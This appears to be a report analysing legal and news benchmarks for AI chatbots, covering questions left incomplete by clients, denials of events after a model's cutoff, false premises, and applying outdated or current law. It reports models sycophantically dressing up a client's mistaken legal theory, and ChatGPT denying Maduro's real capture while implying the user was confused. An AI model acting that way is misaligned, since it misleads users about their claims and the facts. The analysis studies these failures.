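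When a client leaves out facts, a model may assume them. In one case, a withdrawn client complained about an online report that included a photograph, but was evasive about whether the photograph was masked and where the report came from. Kimi K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated, the person in the photograph as identifiable and the parents' right to sue as straightforward. The memo mentioned 82% of the facts but scored zero both for treating them correctly and for addressing the legal issues. It should have listed what the client didn't answer as open questions.

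In another case, the client thought an employer had underpaid his wages by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, and its memo mentioned 95% of the facts. But it built the case on the client's theory without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus, and it addressed none of the legal issues on the experts' list. The memo still got a perfect score for fidelity, which measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims. Developers can't rely on that score to catch this error, because a memo that accurately repeats a client's mistake will always do well on it.

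Zhang and colleagues regard this as a form of sycophancy. The model agrees with the client's theory and then uses its legal knowledge to make that theory look professional. Having the model ask further questions doesn't necessarily help, because it may only seek confirmation. The researchers describe a model that asked for documents to prove that an employee's position had not changed, when it should have asked whether the position had changed.

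### Asking too much and asking too little

A needless question costs the user a little time and patience, while a premature verdict can cost them a claim. A test should therefore penalise the two errors differently. One common way to do this is the F2 score:

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

R, the recall, is the share of incomplete consultations in which the model asks for more information, and P, the precision, is the share of its requests that were necessary. In this formula, one failure to ask for missing information counts as much as four unnecessary requests.

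Claude Opus 5's results in LexPilot imply that it asked for more information in about 361 of the 432 incomplete consultations and 167 of the 432 complete ones. That gives a recall of 0.84, a precision of 0.68 and an F2 score of 0.80. A program that always asked for more information, without reading the case, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a higher F2 score, 0.83. So a high F2 score doesn't prove that a model can tell complete consultations from incomplete ones. A fair report would give each error rate separately, as LexPilot does, and include the score for always asking.

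By the same figures, Claude avoids 265 needless questions but gives 71 premature verdicts compared with a program that always asks. A developer should therefore prefer the program that always asks if a premature verdict does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a needless question (265 ÷ 71). The ratio is surely higher than that for a filing deadline or an eviction, but it may not be for a dispute over a few bundles of cornstalks. Someone who has to answer question after question may also give up before getting any advice. The threshold also depends on how many users leave something out. Half of LexPilot's questions are incomplete, which is close to the 44% in its pilot study, but a service whose intake form already asks for the place and the dates would receive fewer incomplete questions and have less reason to always ask.

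LexPilot's instructions restrict the model unnecessarily by making it either predict the verdict or ask a question. The best answer to the tenant in the cold flat combined advice with a question. It offered to explain how to request a repair, which the tenant could start on immediately, and held back only the deadline until it knew the place and date. When a model answers this way, a needless question delays only one part of the advice, so the model can ask more often.

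## Judging events that happened after training

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, the technology magazine Wired asked four AI systems why the United States had done this. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines had confused the user. The AI search engine Perplexity answered that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Wired reported the test in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, which Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes at length. The other two, Claude and Google's Gemini, did not make this mistake, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

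Nguyen and the tenant with no heating left a decisive fact out of their questions. Wired's question included the decisive fact, but two of the four systems rejected it.

### Why denial prevents a judgment

Two days later, a reporter asked several chatbots a series of questions about Maduro's capture, as Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) recounts. Asked whether the capture was the start of a US takeover, ChatGPT replied "Not yet in the strict sense", which assumes the capture happened. The reporter later asked whether the capture was legal. Gemini, Perplexity and Grok immediately cited the United Nations Charter and the principle of sovereignty, while ChatGPT called the event fictitious. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that whether ChatGPT accepted the event depended on the question.

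The UN Charter generally forbids a state to use force against another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. To decide whether an exception applies, one has to look at what the US forces did and how their government justified it. The moral question also depends on facts, such as who was killed and what the alternatives were. A model that treats the raid itself as false won't assess either question. Adding these details may not help the user, because the model can treat them as more misinformation.

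Denial is one of four ways a system can respond to an event it has no record of. The examples in this table use invented wording.

| Response | Example | Use to someone asking about legality |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the event | "There was no such raid." | None, and it may make the user doubt a true report |
| Treats it as hypothetical | "A raid like this would normally breach the Charter unless it was self-defence." | A conditional verdict, though the user may conclude that the raid is fiction |
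| States its cutoff | "My information ends in September 2024, so I can't tell." | No verdict, but the user knows why and can look elsewhere |
| Searches | "According to today's reports, ..." | A verdict on the reported facts, if the reports are sound |

A system that can't search does best to combine the second and third responses by saying that it has no information about the event, then explaining what would follow if the reports are true. Even a model that confidently called the raid fiction could have given the conditional answer, because the reporter asked whether such an action would be legal.

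### Why a real event can look false

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid. Foreign troops rarely seize a president, and people do ask chatbots about rumours, so there is some reason to doubt the premise of a question about such an event. But the model should not treat the raid's absence from its training data as evidence that it didn't happen, because the data would not mention a raid in January 2026 either way. Absence would be good evidence against a raid in 2023, which the data would almost certainly have mentioned.

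Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems limited by their training cutoffs. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. Its Columbia Journalism Review article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January, after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

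The retest alone doesn't prove this, because far more had been published about the raid by then. But Claude and Gemini avoided the error on the first morning, so the information was probably already available. In Republic World's test, published on the same day as the Tow Center's successful retest, ChatGPT also called the event fictitious and said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. Republic World attributes these answers to GPT-5.2, but that model's training data run to August 2025, and Trump took office that January. The error about the president better fits a model with the September 2024 cutoff answering from memory.

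Searching uses computing resources and delays the answer, so most platforms don't search for every query. An automated router decides when to search, using signals from the prompt and its context that the companies do not disclose. It may skip the search when training data isn't enough. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it used fewer resources on the answer and may have relied on old data. An event's unlikeliness can therefore make the model less likely to accept that it happened and the system less likely to check.

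Wired explains what was in the model's memory, and the Tow Center explains why the system relied on it. The Tow Center calls the failure to search a product defect, which seems fair when companies advertise up-to-date answers and users can't see how the router treats their question. But the Tow Center is too generous to Perplexity when it calls the company's answer technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025". Those words most naturally apply only to the claim that Maduro was still president, and the answer had already denied the invasion without giving a date.

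### Dates and events in the system prompt

A model needs both its training cutoff and today's date to recognise that an event may be too recent for its training data. Developers can supply these in the system prompt. Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from early 2026, have a slot for the current date and time and state a cutoff (the beginning of August 2025 for Sonnet and the end of January 2026 for Opus). In these prompts, Anthropic instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would when talking to someone from today.

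Under the prompts, Claude should also avoid agreeing with or denying claims about later events, since it can't verify them if search is off. It should say that its information may be outdated and direct the user to web search. A model that followed this instruction would not have answered "That didn't happen". The instruction does not include giving a conditional judgment, so a user might still learn nothing about legality. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt, Claude should also use an available tool, such as search, to find missing information before asking the user for it, and should search again if the first results don't address the question.

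xAI's published prompt for Grok takes a different approach. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, quote it as telling the model "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." They also list a cutoff of November 2024 for Grok 4, so the statement can be true only of the system with search. If the system doesn't search, the instruction could encourage the model to trust an outdated memory, though nobody has isolated the effect of either company's prompt.

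Outsiders can't check most of these instructions. Suzgun and colleagues found no published system prompts for GPT-5 or the two Gemini models they tested. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, which might explain a decision to search.

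A developer can also write an event into the prompt, as Anthropic did with the US export controls that made it suspend two models. Software can fill in the date automatically, but somebody has to choose and write up each event. To prevent the denials of 3 January this way, OpenAI would have had to edit its prompt within hours of the raid, and do the same for every other event users might ask about.

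### How accurate are chatbots that do search?

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on fresh news from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 questions per service, 2,100 in total, each with five possible answers. The chatbots were 2024 and 2025 models with web search enabled and training cutoffs in January 2025 or earlier.

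The researchers also wrote questions with a false premise, based on four days of US and Canadian news. In one, they asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed according to the Heritage Foundation. The source article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to a different group. The false-premise questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". All figures in the table are percentages.

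| Chatbot | Correct, all regions | Correct, Hindi | Notices the false premise | Correct, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 80 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 82.0 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | not tested | not tested |

Four chatbots answered more than 90% of ordinary questions correctly, often within a day of the event. When the researchers turned search off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. That was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, probably because many stories were new developments in situations already covered in the models' training data.

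In effect, the study measures what happens after a system has decided to search, not how often a chatbot would deny an event like Maduro's capture. The questions stated the current date, the prompt asked for sources, and the answers to an ordinary question did not include a denial that the event had happened. The researchers also sent their questions through APIs, to which Anthropic's published prompts don't apply, so the results for Claude provide little evidence about whether those prompts work.

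The answer options also made the task easier. On a separate test day in April, the chatbots' overall accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when they had to answer in their own words, as they would for most users.

Most of the 1,497 errors came from the search. In 39%, the system found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a source on the right topic but with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. In 8%, the model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, the category closest to denying a reported event. These errors make up about 1% of all answers, so models seem to rarely reject a report they have found. The breakdown is approximate because three LLM judges sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only 55% of them.

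Every chatbot did worst on the Hindi questions. Average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other BBC services, and search added as little as 15 points for GPT-5, half its gain in English. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English sources. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources put the figure at 10–12%. An answer of 10–12% counted as an error, although it may be right by another way of counting. BBC Hindi also covered more local news, which is harder to find in any language. The researchers searched from US servers, which may have favoured English pages.

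### Accepting false premises

ChatGPT denied in January that a real capture had happened, yet in this study GPT-5, a model from the same company, accepted a false premise in 64 of 100 questions. Making a model more or less sceptical can't solve both problems. The capture was dramatic, while the false details were small and plausible, so how likely a claim sounds is a poor guide to whether it needs checking.

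A wrong detail can also reverse a moral or legal judgment. If a user asks whether a government was right to shell a hospital that a rebel group actually shelled, a model that accepts the premise will condemn the wrong party. A search might not correct the error if the model looks only for material that fits the user's account, as Suzgun and colleagues think happened in their test.

The scores for false premises are harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. The researchers call the last column of the table accuracy, but also describe it as the abstention rate. Claude detected 78% of the false premises but abstained on only 46% of the questions. On the Project 2025 question, a model could have explained that the 53% came from another group and then chosen 53%. The researchers would mark that answer wrong, although the explanation would have warned a user who read it. Grok abstained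 more often than it detected a problem. The researchers credit Grok's powerful search, but a model can also choose "Insufficient information" because it found nothing.

### Access to the web and access to good evidence

A search that runs correctly can still return poor evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 performed with different kinds of information. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each of about 6,100 claims. One claim was that all of McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland.

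The researchers calculated an F1 score for each of the six ratings using F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), which gives precision (P) and recall (R) equal weight. They then averaged the six scores to get macro F1. The models could also answer "Not Enough Information", so a low score may partly reflect withheld answers rather than wrong ones.

Models answering from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models scored 0.06 higher on average, though one scored lower than its non-reasoning counterpart. Search greatly helped OpenAI's models but lowered the scores of Google's, which almost never cited a source. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries most similar to the claim. These are the scores for GPT-4o. The starting figure comes from Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*,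 and the search figure is calculated from the reported gain.

| Information available to GPT-4o | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.27 |
| Web search | about 0.77 |
| Curated summaries | 0.90 |

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, which is true only of the average across both companies' models. For GPT-4o, web search provided most of the improvement that the curated summaries did.

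They also conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't support this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims, so a model only had to recognise it and copy the rating. Some of the gain from web search probably came about the same way, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. A fairer test of reasoning would provide the evidence without the verdicts.

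The result shows how much a system gains when somebody has already checked the claim. On the first morning, nobody had yet checked the claim that Maduro had been captured, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. A hospital or court service could keep a curated collection of its own rules, but no editor can prepare one about an event that hasn't happened yet.

Links in an answer don't guarantee good evidence. GPT-5 included at least one link in 98% of its answers to the news questions but ranked only fifth in accuracy. Publishers can also limit access to good journalism. The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages and has threatened legal action over unauthorised use. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues think this difference may reflect how far each company complies with such restrictions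 as much as how well its search works. A system that follows these restrictions may have to rely on second-hand reports.

### When unreliable sources fill the gap

A data void is a topic that reputable sources have barely covered, so search results on it may come mostly from unreliable sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested for this problem in chatbots, using false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them in two countries and collecting 416 answers.

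Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. An earlier report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers, but that figure included some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. Almost all the citations came from narrow prompts that matched details in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Better sources were available on widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute these results to a shortage of good information rather than successful manipulation of the models. Thirteen prompts are too few to settle this, and someone who wants to mislead chatbots can create such a shortage deliberately by inventing a story that no one else has covered.

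Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". When the question is moral or legal, this may do nearly as much harm as repeating the claim. If a model treats an invented atrocity as disputed, it may make its judgment of a war depend on whether the atrocity happened.

The first hours after an event are likely to resemble a data void, although none of these studies tested them directly. The first public statements about the raid on Caracas included posts by President Trump and his attorney general, Pam Bondi, who announced that Maduro faced charges in New York. The posts were good evidence that the United States had captured him but much weaker evidence that the capture was justified, because they came from the government that had ordered it. A chatbot that searched that morning could therefore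 confirm the event and explain the Charter's rule, but it should have attributed the justification to the US government and made any verdict that relied on it conditional.

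## Applying the wrong version of the law

Courts often have to apply a law that has since been replaced, so the newest information can be wrong for a legal question. A Chinese court deciding in 2023 whether someone must pay under a guarantee from 2016 would normally apply the statutes in force in 2016, even though a new Civil Code replaced them in 2021.

### Why the fact date usually decides

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a law does not apply to events that took place before it was introduced. Kryvoi and Matos (2021), in *Non-Retroactivity as a General Principle of Law*, trace the principle to Roman law and to Cicero, who argued that people should be able to rely on the law without the state later interfering with their rights. A landlord who met every legal requirement in March cannot go back and meet one that parliament added in July. The date of the events therefore usually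 matters more than the date of the judgment or of the user's question.

The principle of non-retroactivity is strongest in criminal law, where Kryvoi and Matos consider it binding under international law. It has exceptions even there. Hungary's 1978 Criminal Code, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Non-retroactivity*, generally applies the law in force when the offence took place, but applies a newer law if that law has dropped the offence or punishes it more leniently. Outside criminal law, Kryvoi and Matos found no universal ban on retroactive laws, and states sometimes pass them, for example on tax or environmental damage.

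China's Supreme People's Court issued detailed rules for the change to the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021. *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2022) gives the rules in Chinese and German. Some of them are listed below in simplified form.

| Situation | Law that applies |
|---|---|
| The facts ended before 2021 | The law of the time |
| The facts began before 2021 and continued afterwards | Usually the Code |
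| The facts ended before 2021, but the Code better protects people's lawful rights, public order and core socialist values | The Code |
| The facts ended before 2021, and the old law had no rule | The Code may apply, unless it clearly reduces a party's rights, adds to their duties or defeats their reasonable expectations |
| The old law had only a general principle, and the Code has a specific rule | The old law, though the judge may use the Code's rule in the reasoning |
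| A contract predates 2021, and the dispute is about performance after that | The Code's relevant contract rules |
| A wrongful act took place before 2021, and the harm appeared later | The Code |

A model therefore needs to know which event matters as well as when it happened. Suppose the stricter camera law took effect in July. If the neighbour took the camera down in May, the old law would govern. If the camera filmed from March to August, a rule like China's for continuing facts would usually bring the dispute under the new law. A user who writes only "since March" hasn't given the model enough information to choose between the two laws.

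### Two opposite errors

A model can apply the wrong version of the law because its training predates a change (post-cutoff staleness) or because it favors the current rule when an earlier one governs (recency bias). *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives a German example of each. In February 2025, a tenant objects to an eviction by email. Email objections had become valid that January, but a model trained only on the earlier rule will wrongly require a signed letter. In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. Such orders were unlawful until the law changed that August, but a model that applies the current rule will wrongly treat this one as lawful.

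The tenant's model wasn't trained on the new rule, whereas the other model may have been trained on both rules and still apply the newer one. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. To tell, one also has to know whether the model's training data included both versions.

The Chinese Civil Code helps separate errors caused by a model's knowledge cutoff from those with other causes. It took effect years before current models' cutoffs, so the cutoff can't explain why a model applies the wrong version of the law.

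### A test built from Chinese judgments

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of choosing the right version of the law Temporal Applicable-Law Determination (TALD). Its benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. The courts cited the Civil Code in half of them and statutes it had replaced, such as the Contract Law, in the other half. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must name the provisions that apply.

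TALD score = provisions for which the model chose the court's version ÷ provisions that the court or the model selected

Suppose a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law, one on breach and one on damages. A model scores 0.5 (1 ÷ 2) if it cites the old provision on breach but the Code's provision on damages. It scores 0 if it cites the Code for both, and 0.67 (2 ÷ 3) if it cites both old provisions plus an irrelevant third.

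The researchers tested nine models in strong reasoning settings. These are the average scores.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.092 | 0.746 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 | 0.765 |
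| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 |

Every model scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law ones. Claude Opus 4.6 cited the Code almost regardless of the facts.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. If a case required three laws, each one the model missed counted as a third of an error, so that cases with many citations did not dominate. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of these weighted errors came from citing the Code when an older law governed. Citing an older law when the Code governed never accounted for more than 14%. In the remaining errors, the model cited neither version of the required law.

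This evidence of a preference for newer law is much clearer than the German study's. Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a recency bias within the models as mixed.

The gap has narrowed in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.410 on old-law cases and 0.682 on new-law cases at medium reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 and 0.717 at its highest effort. Some of this progress may come from models citing the Code less often rather than judging each case better. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from no reasoning to medium effort, it gained 0.29 on old-law cases but lost 0.11 on new-law ones.

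### Could the design explain the gap?

Sampling error is not a serious concern. The researchers tested each model on four samples of 100 cases from each half, or at most 400 of that half's 25,978 cases. But the standard errors were 0.03 or less, while the smallest gap between the two halves, GPT-5.4's, was 0.46.

The penalty for irrelevant provisions lowers every score, so 0.237 doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 chose the right version in 23.7% of cases. A model may also lose points for a sensible provision that the court didn't cite. The penalty can't explain the gap, though, because it also applies to new-law cases, where the models did well.

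The labels are a more serious limitation because they record what judges cited, and judges can make mistakes. Competent judges might also disagree about whether an exception applies, for example whether the Code "better protects" someone's lawful rights, so a model that cites the Code in an old-law case may have a defensible reason. Such disagreement probably doesn't explain a score of 0.014.

The labels may also overstate how well the models do on new-law cases. Some of those judgments may concern events before 2021 to which the court applied the Code under an exception. A model that always cites the Code would get these right without identifying the exception. A high new-law score is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply the rules on which version of the law governs.

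The researchers put half the cases under the old law, but most questions people ask today concern recent events. If one question in twenty fell under the old law, Claude Opus 4.6's average score would be 0.05 × 0.014 + 0.95 × 0.820, or 0.78. A developer who checked only the average might not notice that the model was failing nearly everyone with an older dispute.

### Do models know the old law?

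The models can usually tell the Code from the statutes it replaced, so their errors probably don't come from having forgotten the old statutes or never having learned them properly. Huang and colleagues tested this with 50 questions. In each, they showed the models the text of one provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute. For example, the old Succession Law let a dead child's descendants inherit in that child's place, and the Code extended this to the children of a dead brother or sister. The models answered 88% to 100% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

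The models also did well on 16 questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law, each getting more than 80% right. One question asked which law governs a dispute about performance after 2021 of a contract signed before 2021.

Lack of knowledge is therefore probably not the main cause, but these questions are much easier than the cases. They offer only two options, and the ones about the rules state the decisive fact in a sentence. In a real case, the model has to find that fact in a long story and recall the provision without seeing its text.

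*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, found larger gaps in what models can recall. It gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. GPT-5.4 was right 60% of the time without reasoning and 59% with it. The most common error concerned only the tag that identifies the version. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mostly left the tag out, so some of its answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. When the question named a version and asked whether it was in force on a given date, GPT-5.4 got 67% right without reasoning and 91% with it.

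The two studies are compatible, because recalling the amendments to many statutes is harder than knowing that one famous code took effect in January 2021. A model might do well on the Civil Code and still not know when a less prominent regulation changed.

### More reasoning or a reminder

Choosing a version of the law takes several steps, so longer reasoning could help. Huang and colleagues conclude that it rarely does in old-law cases, but their figures suggest that it helped unevenly and never enough to solve the problem. Four of the eight models they tested at more than one reasoning setting improved. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, and the two smaller Qwen models got worse.

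A reminder in the prompt had a larger effect. The original prompt asked which legal provisions should apply to the case and didn't mention time. The researchers then tested two versions of the system instruction, one with a weak hint and one with a strong hint. The weak hint told the model to consider "the timing of events in the case" and the temporal effect of the law, and to pay attention to "issues of retroactivity," but gave no rule for choosing a version of the law. The strong hint also explained non-retroactivity and its main exceptions.

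The weak hint raised GPT-5.4's score at high effort on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416, about what GPT-5.6 Sol scored without a hint. The table gives old-law scores for some other configurations.

| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
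| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

The weak hint is the best evidence against ignorance of the old law as the explanation, because it contains no legal information. If GPT-5.4 applied the old law more often after a reminder to look at the dates, it must already have known much of that law. The improvement also shows that many of the case descriptions contained enough date information to choose a version of the law.

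Reasoning and hints seem to work best together. The hints helped DeepSeek a great deal with reasoning on but only a little with it off. Without a hint, the models' old-law scores barely correlated with their scores on three general reasoning benchmarks (0.15 to 0.19). With the strong hint, the correlations were 0.46 to 0.76. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 10 to 13 configurations, several of them the same model at different settings. But the pattern makes sense if models normally apply the Code before their reasoning can help.

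To look for signs of this, Huang and colleagues measured how uncertain four open models were about their next word when their reasoning mentioned a statute or its validity. Uncertainty rose with both hints in all four models, as one would expect if the models had begun to consider alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that the rise doesn't prove the models did so. A prompt that raises exceptions might make the wording of the reasoning less predictable without improving the choice.

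The main weakness of this experiment is that the researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that simply made models cite older statutes more often would also have raised these scores. The strong hint includes an instruction to check whether the timing "requires applying the old law", which could lead a model to apply the Contract Law to a sale made last year. The hints didn't push every model towards old law, since Qwen3-30B without reasoning did worse with them, but only tests on new-law cases could show whether the hints cause errors there.

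GPT-5.4 nearly always fails on old-law cases under the original prompt, but does much better when told to check the dates. The original prompt measures the model's default behaviour, so a study that used only that prompt would have underestimated the model's ability. The results still matter for anyone who uses a fixed prompt, because a legal product with a similar prompt would also give users the default behaviour.

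A reminder is easy to add, and one sentence about dates could cover every dispute in which the law has changed. But even with the strong hint, most scores in the table stayed below 0.5, and a reminder doesn't help if the user left out the date. A developer would also have to test the reminder on the system that users will get. With the weak hint and the same prompt and settings, Qwen3-235B scored 0.33 through an API and 0.52 on the researchers' own computers. That difference is too large for the choice of cases to explain easily.

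### Precedents that courts have overruled

In the United States, both courts and legislatures change the law. The Supreme Court can overrule one of its earlier decisions, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. A lawyer who relies on an overruled decision makes much the same mistake as one who cites a repealed statute.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise that a precedent has been overruled when given the evidence. They collected 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. In each of three tasks, the model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words.

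In the first task, models had to name the case or cases that the decision had overruled. In the second, they were given the earlier case and had to say whether the later one had overruled it, so the right answer was always "true". In the third, they had to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. Models could also answer "unknown" in the second and third tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

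| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 12 | 92 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can handle simple chronology but don't understand the legal reasoning. The third task only requires comparing two years given in the prompt, while the first requires following a long argument. Flash-Lite once answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case, although it rejected most such claims when asked about them directly.

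The third task is weak evidence that a model understands even simple chronology, because a model that always answered "false" would get full marks. Qwen3-235B scored 97% but confirmed almost none of the true statements, so its score is little evidence of that understanding. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did distinguish the true statements from the reversed ones. Both answered "false" to all the reversed statements, while GPT-5 answered "false" to 55 of the 236 true ones and Gemini to only 5.

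The second task may underestimate Gemini's legal understanding. Gemini named the right case 73% of the time, but confirmed the overruling only 42% of the time when the question named the case. Most of its other answers were "unknown". The answer format probably explains this difference, as it did with moral dilemmas. The first task is also strict, because a model got no credit for naming only one of two overruled cases. The gap between chronology and legal understanding is real for these models, all from 2025, but it is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

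All five models did worse on decisions from before 1882 than on those since 1954. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 127 of the 154 decisions since 1954 (82%) but in 6 of the 17 from before 1882 (35%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 75% and 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few early cases.

The models read older opinions less accurately than modern ones. This is not recency bias, because they weren't choosing between an older rule and a newer one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training data dominated by modern legal writing, which would leave models less familiar with archaic terms and citation styles. GPT-5 may also have recalled well-known modern overrulings from its training, and the study can't distinguish this from better reading of modern opinions.

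## Grounding legal answers in retrieved sources

With retrieval, a model doesn't have to rely on its training for the law, but whether this works depends on what the system fetches and how the model uses it. A good test case is the German tenant, whom Prior and colleagues call M, who received an eviction notice on 10 February 2025 and objected by email on 20 February. Section 574b of the German Civil Code used to require a signed letter for such an objection. It now requires only "text form", meaning a readable statement on a durable medium that names its sender, so an email qualifies.

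### Six steps from question to answer

A retrieval system for statutes can reach this answer in six steps, and each can fail.

| Step | In M's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question | Is an objection by email valid? | The system picks the wrong legal issue |
| Extract the fact date | 20 February 2025 | The question has no date, or several |
| Choose the statute | The Civil Code | The answer depends on another statute as well |
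| Keep only versions then in force | Section 574b as amended | The database lacks the right version, or an exception makes another version apply |
| Rank the passages | Section 574b comes first | The right provision shares few words with the question |
| Answer from the passages | The objection is valid | The model misreads the text or relies on memory |

In *Hallucination-Free?*, an audit of commercial research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, but the tool picked the wrong issue and retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

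Selecting the right law by date is harder than it looks. M's question contains two dates, but the same version of section 574b was in force on both, so the system can use either. If the landlord had given notice in December and M had objected in January, the system would need to use the January date, because the form of an objection depends on the law on the day it is made. A program that only searches for date patterns can't make that choice. A strict date filter can also remove the right law. Under China's rules for its Civil Code, courts sometimes apply the Code to events from before it took effect, and a filter set to the date of those events would exclude it.

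Filtering by date works less well for court decisions, because a decision that is still valid can describe a rule that no longer applies. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. The tool relied on a case that no court had overturned, but that case described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

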